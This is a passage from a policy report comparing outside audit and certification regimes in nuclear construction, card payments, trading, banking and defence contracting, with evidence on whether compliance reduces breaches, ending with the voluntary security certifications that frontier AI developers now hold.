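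However, even a nuclear design changes during construction. Southern Nuclear asked for 195 licence amendments in that period, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*, a slide presentation. By August 2022, a refusal would have idled a reactor on which the owners had spent billions of dollars. The process eases the pressure to approve by dividing the decision into hundreds of small ones, since rejecting a single closure notice has little effect. But the NRC has never had to refuse a finished plant under these rules, so nobody knows how firmly it would act.

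Inspection costs little compared with the plant. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts for Southern Nuclear, reports 143,000 hours of inspection for the two units up to mid-2022, including indirect work such as travel. The NRC charged between about $260 and $290 an hour in those years, so inspection cost roughly $40 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the units' cost of around $35 billion. This excludes licence reviews and the company's own work on thousands of pages of evidence. Unit 4 needed about 19,100 hours of direct inspection, against 34,400 at Unit 3, which suggests that much of the inspection cost came from doing it for the first time.

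How much time regulation added is harder to settle. The owners had planned to finish the units in 2016 and 2017. Speaking for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute in *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned*, Nichol (2022) blames regulation for delaying the design approval by 11 months and the licence by 8 months, both before the gate. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay during construction and that each finding took about a week, but they are judging their own agency, and the week excludes the months of cable repairs. Even so, the plant needed properly separated cables whether or not anyone was checking, and much of the delay had other causes, including the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor's designer.

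### Changes to the rules

Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend that inspectors choose their sample from whatever safety-related work is under way. At Vogtle, inspectors had to cover a list of entries chosen in advance, and they wasted time chasing them whenever the construction schedule slipped. A sample chosen from current work would also be harder to prepare for, because the NRC had posted the Vogtle list on its website.

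Other changes aim to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set a 25-month deadline for the NRC to decide on certain combined licences that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to set an 18-month limit for new reactor applications and to rewrite its regulations, including those on security, with final rules due by November 2026. In October 2024 the NRC proposed another licensing route, Part 53, for newer types of reactor. The proposal kept ITAAC for combined licences.

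The new deadlines apply to the decision to grant a licence, not to the finding at the end of construction. According to the NRC's account of the process, updated in August 2026, a company still cannot operate its plant until the agency has made that finding. But a faster review could weaken this check if it left the NRC less time to get the criteria right, since a badly worded criterion can cause trouble for a long time, as it did at Vogtle.

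## How are payment, trading and banking systems checked?

A bank or broker may change its software every week, whereas a nuclear plant stays much the same for decades. No regulator could inspect each change before it goes live, so most require firms to test their own systems and keep the evidence for examiners to review later. These checks are separate from the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The table shows which checks are required before operations begin in each part of finance and which are repeated.

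| | Before the start | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | The merchant shows its bank that it meets the card industry's standard | Yearly assessment, outside scans every three months |
| Trading algorithms, EU | The firm tests the algorithm, and a designated person authorises it | Yearly review and stress test |
| Access to stock markets, US | The broker puts controls on its orders | Regular reviews, yearly certificate from the chief executive |
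| Bank models | Someone independent of the developers validates the model | Monitoring and further validation |
| New US banks | Examiners visit before the bank opens | Examinations every 12 to 18 months, more often at first |
| Attack tests on large EU financial firms | Nothing | At least one test every three years |

### The card industry's standard

Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council to write common rules, known as PCI DSS, for everyone who handles card data. The current version, the Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has 12 main requirements, which range from encrypting card numbers to recording who looks at them. The card companies and the banks that process payments for merchants, not the Council, decide who must comply, and they enforce the standard through their contracts.

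Because of such contracts, a merchant has to show its bank that it complies with PCI DSS before it can open an account for card payments, and must keep showing this to keep the account (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*). A merchant that ignores the standard could lose the ability to take cards, which gives the standard more force than most voluntary schemes have. Mitch and colleagues expect that a certification scheme run by AI companies would have weak incentives, because a company that stayed out would risk little more than its reputation.

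Larger merchants are checked more closely. Under most card companies' programmes, a merchant with more than 6 million transactions a year needs an on-site audit, and one with between 1 and 6 million may need one. Smaller merchants, who are the great majority, fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a remote scan. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire, so the checks on most merchants rely largely on what they report about themselves.

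A Qualified Security Assessor, who works for a company that the Council has approved, does the on-site audit. The assessor first confirms the scope, meaning the people, sites and computers that handle card data or could affect its security. She then tests every requirement that applies through records, observation and interviews, much as a grid auditor does. She may test only a sample of the computers, but she must choose it herself from the complete list and pick a different one each year so that faults in the other computers don't stay hidden.

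The results go into a Report on Compliance, which the company sends to its bank or card company with a shorter signed attestation. A requirement is met only once the company has put the control in place and the assessor has checked it, so a control planned for next month doesn't count. This is stricter than the grid's rule on patches, which a company can sometimes meet with a dated plan.

The PCI Security Standards Council requires merchants to have an approved scanning company check their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. A merchant being assessed for the first time has no track record to examine, so it needs only one passing scan, proof that it has corrected any flaws, and a written procedure for future scans. After that, it must have a passing scan for every quarter.

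### Two ways to comply

A company can meet most requirements in two ways. Under the defined approach, it follows the requirement as written, and the assessor uses the test printed beside it. Under the customised approach, it meets the requirement's stated objective by its own method. This option takes more paperwork, and the Council intends it for organisations that already manage risk well.

For example, companies must compare critical files at least once a week to catch unauthorised changes. The objective is that nobody can make such a change without setting off an alert. A company whose software reports every change within seconds might use the customised approach and drop the weekly comparison. The standard has no ready-made test for that software, so the assessor must devise one, perhaps by having someone alter a file and timing the alert. This gives the company more flexibility but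 makes the result depend more on the assessor's skill. Companies can't use the customised approach for some requirements, including the quarterly outside scan.

A company that can't meet a requirement as written, for a documented technical or business reason, can instead use a compensating control, a different measure that sufficiently reduces the risk. The assessor must review this control every year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* says that people often misunderstand compensating controls and the customized approach.

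PCI DSS also requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network, at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester may be an employee if they are independent of the people who run the systems. The Council's guidance warns that a test that finds nothing is usually a sign of a poor tester and shouldn't reassure the company.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested how well the scans work by building an online shop called BuggyCart from software that real merchants use and planting 35 flaws in it. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of them, and a merchant had to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The other six flaws, such as storing cards' security codes in the database, can't be seen from outside.

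The researchers then signed up for six scanning services, four of which the Council had approved. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers repaired only what the service told them to, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained once the shop had its certificate.

| Service | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
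| Scanner 2, approved | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5, approved | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, approved, with a shared system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6, not approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3, not approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still sent sensitive information, such as passwords, without encryption. None found the two places where an attacker could send commands to the database through a login form (SQL injection). Some services also found serious flaws and let them pass. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two treated this as an automatic failure, as the Council's guide for scanning companies requires. The paper's detailed results show that five of the six services broke the guide, although its abstract says all six did.

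The researchers also checked 1,203 real online shops, using 17 tests that were safe to run on live sites. They found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw for which they should have lost their certificate. Much of this figure comes from the 760 shops that loaded code from other companies without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. Fewer shops had the more alarming faults, but 169 accepted unencrypted connections and 112 ran remote-access software with known security flaws.

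The survey is weaker evidence than the test site, because the researchers assumed, but couldn't confirm, that the shops had passed a scan. The scanning services may have missed the flaws, the banks may have ignored the reports, or some shops may never have ordered a scan. The test site shows directly what the services did, but it was a single site in 2019, and the researchers did not study on-site audits.

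The Council told the researchers that it regularly warns scanning companies or removes them from its list after customer feedback. It also requires applicants to pass a trial on its own test sites, which it keeps changing so that nobody can learn the answers. Few industries test their auditors this way, although it is the most direct way to find out what an auditor misses.

### Heartland, certified in April and breached in May

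Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, received its PCI DSS certificate in April 2008, and intruders got into its payment system in May. In a statement carried by the trade publication Electronic Payments International, the company said that nothing significant had changed in between and that it had passed in each of the past five years.

Federal prosecutors later said that attackers first entered the company's corporate network in December 2007, using SQL injection, and eventually stole about 130 million card numbers. If that date is right, the attackers were already in the network when the company received its certificate, though perhaps not in the part that the assessor examined.

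Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Visa then removed it from the list of compliant companies, along with RBS WorldPay, another processor that had suffered a breach. American Banker's *Visa Removes RBS Worldpay, Heartland From Compliant List* reported that Visa would consider relisting them once they had submitted new compliance reports. In the meantime, Heartland could keep processing Visa payments under strict conditions. Cutting it off would have hurt the merchants who depended on it. The heavier sanction was financial. Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010) announced that Heartland would pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the stolen cards.

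Visa maintained that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. Dissent (2009), a pseudonymous blogger on data breaches, pointed to a commentary suggesting that Visa was rewriting history. Visa may have been right about Heartland, since a company can fall out of compliance the day after the assessor leaves. But if every breach is taken as proof that the victim wasn't compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. Any merchant who chose Heartland in May 2008 because it was certified would also have relied on a certification that Visa later disowned.

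### Testing a trading algorithm

Trading software can lose large sums in minutes, so regulators focus more on what happens before it goes live. The main EU rules are in a 2017 regulation usually called RTS 6. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm has to check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in a stressed market, and communicates properly with the exchange's computers. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the launch. The firm must also set initial limits, such as on the number of securities the algorithm may trade and the size of its orders.

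A firm's own staff decide whether a trading algorithm is ready, and the exchange requires the firm to certify that it has tested the algorithm. The firm also judges which updates are "substantial". No regulator approves the algorithm, and nobody outside the firm has to examine it before trading starts. A supervisor can ask for the records later, so a firm that skips the tests risks being caught.

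RTS 6 also requires checks after launch. Every year the firm must review its algorithms and controls in a validation report, which its internal auditors check. It must also test whether its systems can handle twice their peak message volume from the past six months. During trading, the software must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, and staff must be able to cancel every open order at once. If an algorithm repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated person turns it back on.

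The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous orders and any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't prescribe a test for each new algorithm.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

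Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it prepared its order-routing software for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong.

The software still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a large order into small ones, and a counter stopped it once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers intended to replace Power Peg with the new code and to switch that code on with the setting that had once activated Power Peg.

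From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders when it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, Knight's servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, so those servers ran Power Peg too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

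Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders coming in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

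Knight's chief executive had signed the certificate for 2012. The SEC called it defective because it didn't say that the controls complied with the rule. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under that rule.

Testing the new code would probably not have revealed the problem, because the new code worked. The failure came from an untested change made in 2005 and an installation that nobody checked. An auditor who read the test results for the July release could have missed both. She would have had to ask for the installation procedure and find that none existed, or compare the software on all eight servers, which might have taken a few minutes.

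### Validating a bank's models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot money laundering and estimate losses. A faulty model can go unnoticed for years because it still produces plausible numbers. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this risk. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

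SR 11-7 asked banks to have each model validated by people who hadn't built it and had no stake in its approval. They could be employees, but they needed the expertise and standing to challenge the developers. For a model that predicts mortgage defaults, a validator would first examine its theory and data. If the data came only from years of rising house prices, the model might badly underestimate defaults in a slump. The validator would then plan how to monitor the model in use, and would compare its predictions with actual defaults. If it had predicted that 2 per cent of borrowers would default and 4 per cent did, the developers would have to explain the gap.

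A validator can do much of this work before the bank uses the model, since she can test its predictions on old loans that the developers didn't use to build it. SR 11-7 said that if she found serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits, until the developers had fixed them. The bank also had to review each model at least once a year. The guidance wasn't law, but examiners could criticise a bank that fell short of it, and large banks built validation departments in response.

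On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn at the same time, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and an OCC handbook for examiners.

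The new text still covers independent roles, validation and monitoring, but it has much less force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they would soon ask for comments on how banks use them. A bank that lets an AI agent assess loan files must still operate safely, but the guidance doesn't tell it how to validate the agent.

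In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own models to calculate its capital requirement for loans, the cushion it must hold against losses. It must generally have used a similar rating system in its own business for at least three years before getting permission, so the supervisor can study how the system performed while a standard formula still set the bank's capital. The bank also needs permission for material changes to the models. This process takes far longer than an in-house validation, but it suits models that change rarely. Outside review is also useful here because a bank would save a lot of money if its model understated its risks.

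### The examination before a bank opens

A group that wants to open a national bank in the United States applies to the OCC for a charter and to the FDIC for deposit insurance. If the OCC accepts the plan, it gives preliminary approval. From that date, the group has 12 months to raise its capital and 18 months to open. Before opening, it hires managers, writes lending and security policies, signs contracts with suppliers and installs its computer systems.

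The OCC then conducts a pre-opening examination. Examiners check that the bank has received its capital, the directors have adopted the policies, and the staff and systems are ready for customers. They may ask for the test results for the software that keeps the accounts, or ask who would respond if the payment link failed on a Saturday. If the bank isn't ready, it can't open until it fixes the problems.

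Examiners can't judge the quality of loans that a bank hasn't made yet, so US regulators return soon after it opens. The FDIC plans a limited examination of a new bank under its supervision within six months of opening, and a full one within 12 months. After the early years, the law generally requires a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition.

Britain also lets new banks open in stages. Regulators can license a bank with a restriction, usually a limit of £50,000 on its total deposits, while it finishes building its systems. The bank normally has up to 12 months to satisfy the regulators that they can lift the restriction. This lets regulators examine a bank that is already running, when few customers would suffer if it failed.

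### Attacking a live bank

In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a programme in which hired testers imitate real attacks on a financial firm's live systems. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common testing method that national authorities could adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for firms that authorities select, mostly large or important ones. These firms must normally run a test at least every three years.

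These are called threat-led penetration tests. The testers start from intelligence about who is likely to attack the firm and how, and the firm's defenders don't know that a test is under way. An ordinary penetration test often covers one system at a time, with the operators' knowledge.

Suppose an authority selects a large retail bank. The bank forms a control team, a few trusted people who run the test in secret. Under the detailed rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, the team has six months to propose a scope, which lists the critical services to test and the systems behind them. The authority must approve the scope, so the bank can't simply leave out its weakest system.

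An outside intelligence company then studies the bank as a criminal would. Its report might describe a gang that has robbed other banks through their payment systems, and list employees' passwords that are already for sale online. The control team chooses at least three scenarios from the report. The testers write a plan for these scenarios, and the authority approves the plan too.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. In the second week, an accountant opens a fake job offer, which gives the testers access to her laptop. In the fifth, they find an administrator's password in a shared folder. They then fail to get into the payment network, so the control team gives them a login so they can test what lies inside. Attackers with more time might have got in unaided. The testers reach a screen where they could approve a false payment, take a picture of it and stop. The control team can halt the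 test at any point if it threatens the bank's service.

A test on live systems could interrupt payments, so the bank has to plan for that risk. Testing a copy would avoid the risk but miss weaknesses such as shared folders, forgotten accounts and tired night-shift staff. Even a live test covers only a few routes into the bank, and other attackers might try different ones.

The defenders learn about the test once the attack is over. The testers have four weeks to report what they did, and the defenders write their own account of what they noticed. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides review the attack together. They might discover that the system had recorded the stolen password's use at 2 a.m. but nobody had set an alert for it.

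Once the authority is satisfied with these reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, the person responsible and a deadline. The bank could change the administrator's password in a minute, but the plan would also have to address why the password was in the folder, perhaps because the IT staff had no secure place to keep shared passwords.

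The authority attests that the test followed the rules but does not give the bank a pass or fail. Authorities in other EU countries can accept this attestation instead of demanding their own test. The bank stays open whatever the testers found, but its supervisors receive the repair plan and can ask for proof that the bank has carried it out.

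## Do compliance audits make organisations more secure?

The case for audits rests on three claims. There is strong evidence that audits find non-compliance that self-attestation hides, mixed evidence that they raise compliance, and thin evidence that compliance reduces breaches. After an attack test, for example, a bank knows about some of its weaknesses and has a plan to repair them, but that doesn't prove it will suffer fewer break-ins.

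### What auditors found when they looked

In June 2018 the US Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general whether contractors were protecting "controlled unclassified information". This is material that isn't classified but still needs safeguarding, such as technical data on weapons. The contracts required companies to meet 110 security requirements set out by NIST. The contracting offices had no process for checking whether companies met them before awarding a contract, and the department didn't know which contractors held the information.

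The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, mostly because a contract had expired or the company kept no controlled unclassified information on its own systems. The auditors added a company they had examined the year before, but they could assess security at only nine of the resulting ten because one used government equipment.

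All nine companies had weaknesses. Seven allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known flaws, and six didn't protect data on removable devices such as USB sticks. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a token, as well as a password. The report's list of findings counts seven companies that failed to enforce it, but the detailed text describes gaps at all nine.

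Some of the reasons were mundane. At one small company, Contractor D in the report, computers locked only after an hour without use because employees had complained about typing their passwords too often. The company kept no visitor log because it had few visitors. Its system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses.

The auditors did not choose a statistical sample, so the results from nine companies can't be used to estimate what share of the 12,075 fell short. Some of the weaknesses also weren't clear breaches. For example, the NIST list requires computers to lock after a period of inactivity but doesn't say how long, and the inspector general criticised companies for choosing long periods. Still, every company assessed had serious gaps, which suggests that the problem was common.

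The US health department's audits give a better idea of how common non-compliance is, because its Office for Civil Rights selected organisations at random within categories such as hospitals and pharmacies. The office's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers 166 health care organisations and 41 business associates, such as billing companies, that handle patient records for them. The office conducted desk audits, without site visits, and gave each organisation ten working days to send in documents.

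The office audited 63 of the 166 organisations on security and the other 103 on privacy and breach notices. It rated them on each requirement from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for no evidence of a serious attempt to comply. A rating of 3 meant the organisation had tried to comply but had done so inadequately.

| Requirement | Organisations audited | Rated 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risks to electronic records | 63 | 59 |
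| Analyse those risks | 63 | 54 |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 92 |
| Post the privacy notice on the website | 103 | 25 |
| Tell people about a breach in time | 103 | 23 |

Organisations did best on the two requirements that outsiders can easily check. The business associates did about as badly on security as the health care organisations, and 36 of the 41 fell short on reducing risks.

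The office chose requirements that earlier audits and investigations had shown to be weak spots, so these results probably understate overall compliance with HIPAA. A desk audit also mostly measures paperwork, so a clinic that protects its records well but writes little down would do badly, and a careless clinic with good documents might pass.

Neither set of audits compared an organisation's own signed score with an outsider's, but a case that the US Justice Department settled in March 2025 allows that comparison. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had reported a score of 104 against the NIST list, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its entry and paid $4.6 million to settle. This is a single case that came to light because it was bad, but it shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be.

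### Whether audited organisations improve

Some organisations improve their security during the audit. Contractor A had no multifactor authentication when its audit began, and by the end it was locking out users who hadn't activated it. Contractor E shortened the time before its computers locked.

Contractor H, the company that the DoD Office of Inspector General had examined before, made less progress. In March 2018 the auditors had reported that staff could copy sensitive data to unapproved devices, that the company didn't oversee the firm guarding its network, and that it kept no proper activity logs. By November the first two problems remained, and the company had bought a logging tool but set it up on only 18 of more than 200 machines. It had plans to fix all three problems, but only a further check could show whether it did.

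The HIPAA audits had much weaker follow-up. Many organisations agreed with their draft findings and promised changes. But according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the Office for Civil Rights did not require them to fix the problems or confirm that they had. The office identified more than 70 organisations with serious problems and opened further reviews of three. The audits also covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in the office's audit manual, and none of the physical or technical safeguards, so an organisation with an unsecured network could still have received top ratings.

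The Office for Civil Rights replied that the audits were voluntary and meant to help, and that the law lets an organisation pay a fine instead of fixing a fault. The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed, because an organisation that has paid a fine must still comply. In July 2026 it closed three of its four recommendations as implemented and the fourth, on getting faults corrected promptly, as unimplemented.

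Audits could also improve security at organisations that are never audited, if managers fear they might be next. Under HIPAA, they had little reason to, because the Office for Civil Rights audited only 207 of more than a million organisations in two years. Its 2012 audits had found widespread problems with risk analysis, and most of the organisations it audited four years later had the same problems.

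These cases suggest that audits raise compliance when someone returns to check the repairs and the organisation has something to lose. However, none compares audited organisations with similar ones that had no audit, so they can't show how large the effect is.

### Certification before a defence contract

The Defense Department responded to the contractors' failures with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A company can't win a contract without the required CMMC status, and the level required depends on the information the company will handle.

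| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that isn't public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An authorised assessment firm, or the company itself for less critical contracts, every three years |
| 3 | The same, for the most sensitive programmes | The 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

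According to Secureframe, a compliance software company, the department estimates that 93 per cent of the companies that handle controlled unclassified information would need an outside assessment at Level 2. Another 5 per cent would assess themselves, and 2 per cent would need Level 3.

A Level 2 assessor looks for evidence on 320 items, according to GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*. The company starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. A company that meets every requirement gets a three-year certificate, and a senior official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

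A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate and a corrective action plan, but the certificate lapses if it doesn't finish the repairs within 180 days. The plan can include only requirements worth 1 point, with one partial exception for encryption, and a few of the 1-point requirements can't be postponed. Contractor D would have failed on two counts, because multifactor authentication is worth more than 1 point and a record of who enters the building is one of the 1-point requirements that can't be postponed.

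The U.S. Department of War planned to phase in CMMC over three years. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessments, according to the department's notice *About CMMC* (2025). Companies had to submit a signed affirmation with their score, and the department could require outside certification for selected contracts. From 10 November 2026, outside certification was to become a normal condition of Level 2 contracts.

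The department suspended that step in July 2026, according to SecurityMetrics and ISI's *CMMC Timeline Planning in 2026*. Both firms sell compliance services and have a motive to make deadlines sound urgent, so their reports of a delay are more believable. Unless the department lifts the suspension, most contractors will continue to assess themselves, seven years after the inspector general showed how badly unchecked promises had worked.

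Assessors were scarce even before the suspension. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* counts about 97 authorised firms for more than 80,000 organisations that need Level 2. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete more than one every working day. With so few assessors, a mandatory assessment would keep out companies with good security as well as those with bad security, because nobody had assessed them yet.

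### Regimes without enough staff or upkeep

A similar shortage caused FedRAMP's backlog of cloud services awaiting authorisation. In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks of a provider's systems, and lets providers apply without a federal agency's sponsorship. That summer the GSA reported more than 100 authorisations so far that fiscal year, over twice the previous year's total. The backlog has shrunk, but the number of approvals doesn't show whether the newly approved services are as secure as the old ones.

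As of mid-2024, the Office for Civil Rights had carried out no audits since 2017. It was already short of HIPAA investigators, and it told Congress that it lacked the money for audits. It has since begun a round of 50, covering the security rules most relevant to hacking and ransomware. Those rules are a better subject for audits than website notices, but 50 audits cover an even smaller share of the million regulated organisations than the earlier 207 did.

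The chemical-site programme, CFATS, whose cybersecurity guidance had long been neglected, lost its legal authority when Congress let it lapse on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, has said that more than a third of its inspections found at least one security gap. Sites can still follow the old rules voluntarily, but the agency can't inspect them or make them fix anything.

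In January 2024, after CFATS had ended, hackers broke into the online system where chemical sites had filed their vulnerability assessments and security plans. The agency found no evidence that they had copied anything, but couldn't rule out that they had seen the files. Any audit regime that collects descriptions of many organisations' weaknesses creates a target that someone has to protect, even after the programme ends.

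### Whether compliance prevents breaches

The simplest test is to compare certified organisations with uncertified ones. The British government says that organisations with the controls of its Cyber Essentials scheme in place make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme covers basics such as firewalls and prompt updates, which may well prevent many attacks. But organisations choose whether to join, and those whose managers care about security are more likely to apply. They would probably have had fewer breaches anyway.

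Statisticians call this a selection effect, and it can also work in the opposite direction. Companies with valuable data attract more attackers and face more pressure to get certified, so certified companies could have more breaches even if the certificate helped. Audits may also lead organisations to keep better logs and detect breaches they would once have missed, which makes them look less secure in the statistics. A certificate can also be a poor measure of compliance. Payment scanners certified a test shop full of known flaws, so a study that treated every certified shop as compliant would tend to understate the effect of real compliance.

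To qualify for US government payments for adopting electronic records, hospitals had to attest that they met standards that included a security risk analysis. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tried to deal with selection by matching hospitals that had attested with similar ones that hadn't, then comparing how their breaches changed. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later, and breaches by malicious insiders showed no link to attestation. These mixed results concern the hospitals' own attestations, not outside audits.

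A regulator could get a clearer answer by choosing at random whom to audit, then tracking both the audited organisations and the others. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, and *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. This is good evidence that an inspection can change outcomes as well as paperwork. Security is a harder case, though, because attackers, unlike workplace hazards, can look for another way in when a company fixes a weakness.

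The health department also randomly chose which organisations to audit, so someone could compare their later breaches with those of organisations it didn't choose. But large breaches are rare, and 207 organisations are probably too few to reveal anything but a huge effect. National totals don't help much either. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022, and there were no audits for most of that time. But ransomware was spreading through many other industries in those years, so the rise doesn't show what more audits would have prevented.

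A lack of public data also kept Mitch and colleagues at RAND from saying which kind of regime gives the best security. Companies rarely publish failed attacks or unexploited weaknesses, and the regulators who see audit findings often keep them secret, as NERC and FERC now do with grid security violations.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics argue that audits lead organisations to focus on satisfying auditors. Collecting screenshots for an assessor leaves a security team less time to look for intruders. Managers may also treat a certificate as proof that no more security work is needed.

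Sometimes the required measure does harm. For years, many standards made people change their passwords every few months. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied old passwords from a US university and found that people often made small, predictable changes. For 17 per cent of the accounts, someone who knew the previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017. Organisations can still comply with PCI DSS by requiring a change every 90 days where a password is an account's only protection, and an auditor must accept this even if everyone involved knows that the new passwords are predictable.

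The objection is strongest for organisations that already have basic security. When most of the contractors in an audit have weak passwords and unfixed flaws, just meeting the audit's requirements would make them more secure.

Outcome-based rules partly address the objection, because a company can drop a useless measure if it achieves the required result another way. They also make it easier to excuse a bad decision. Contractor F told the DoD Office of Inspector General that it didn't need multifactor authentication because its buildings were so well guarded. Contractor G said it had weighed the risk of letting staff use any USB stick, but it had no formal risk assessment to support this. Mitch and colleagues therefore want the regulator to review and approve the plans that companies make under flexible rules. These reviews need skilled staff, which the HIPAA and FedRAMP programmes lacked.

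An attack test is harder to pass with paperwork. If testers can guess an administrator's password, it doesn't matter how recently she changed it. But each test covers only a few routes of attack, and a company can prepare for the attacks it expects testers to try. A penetration test can also become a formality if the company hires the cheapest tester and sets a narrow scope. The EU's rules for banks guard against this by giving the authority the final say on the test's scope and plan.

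## What outside checks do frontier AI developers face now?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a frontier AI developer to pass an outside audit before training or releasing a model. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. For now, developers mostly agree to outside security reviews voluntarily, often to satisfy business customers.

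### Certificates for customers

A bank that wants to send its data to an AI company often asks for a SOC 2 report first. An accounting firm writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always include security, and the AI company can add others, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Type 2 reports for their business products.

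The company describes its own system and controls, and the accountant tests them against the criteria. If she finds that 2 of the 25 former employees in her sample kept their accounts too long, she lists this as an exception, and each customer decides whether it matters. The public seldom learns of such exceptions, because companies normally share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

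ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company has assessed its risks, assigned responsibilities and chosen suitable controls. The standard lists 93 controls, and the company has to explain why it left any out. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between. ISO 42001, published in 2023, works much the same way but covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for a system and how the company assesses its effects on people. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. A company could earn an ISO 42001 certificate without showing that its model weights are hard to steal.

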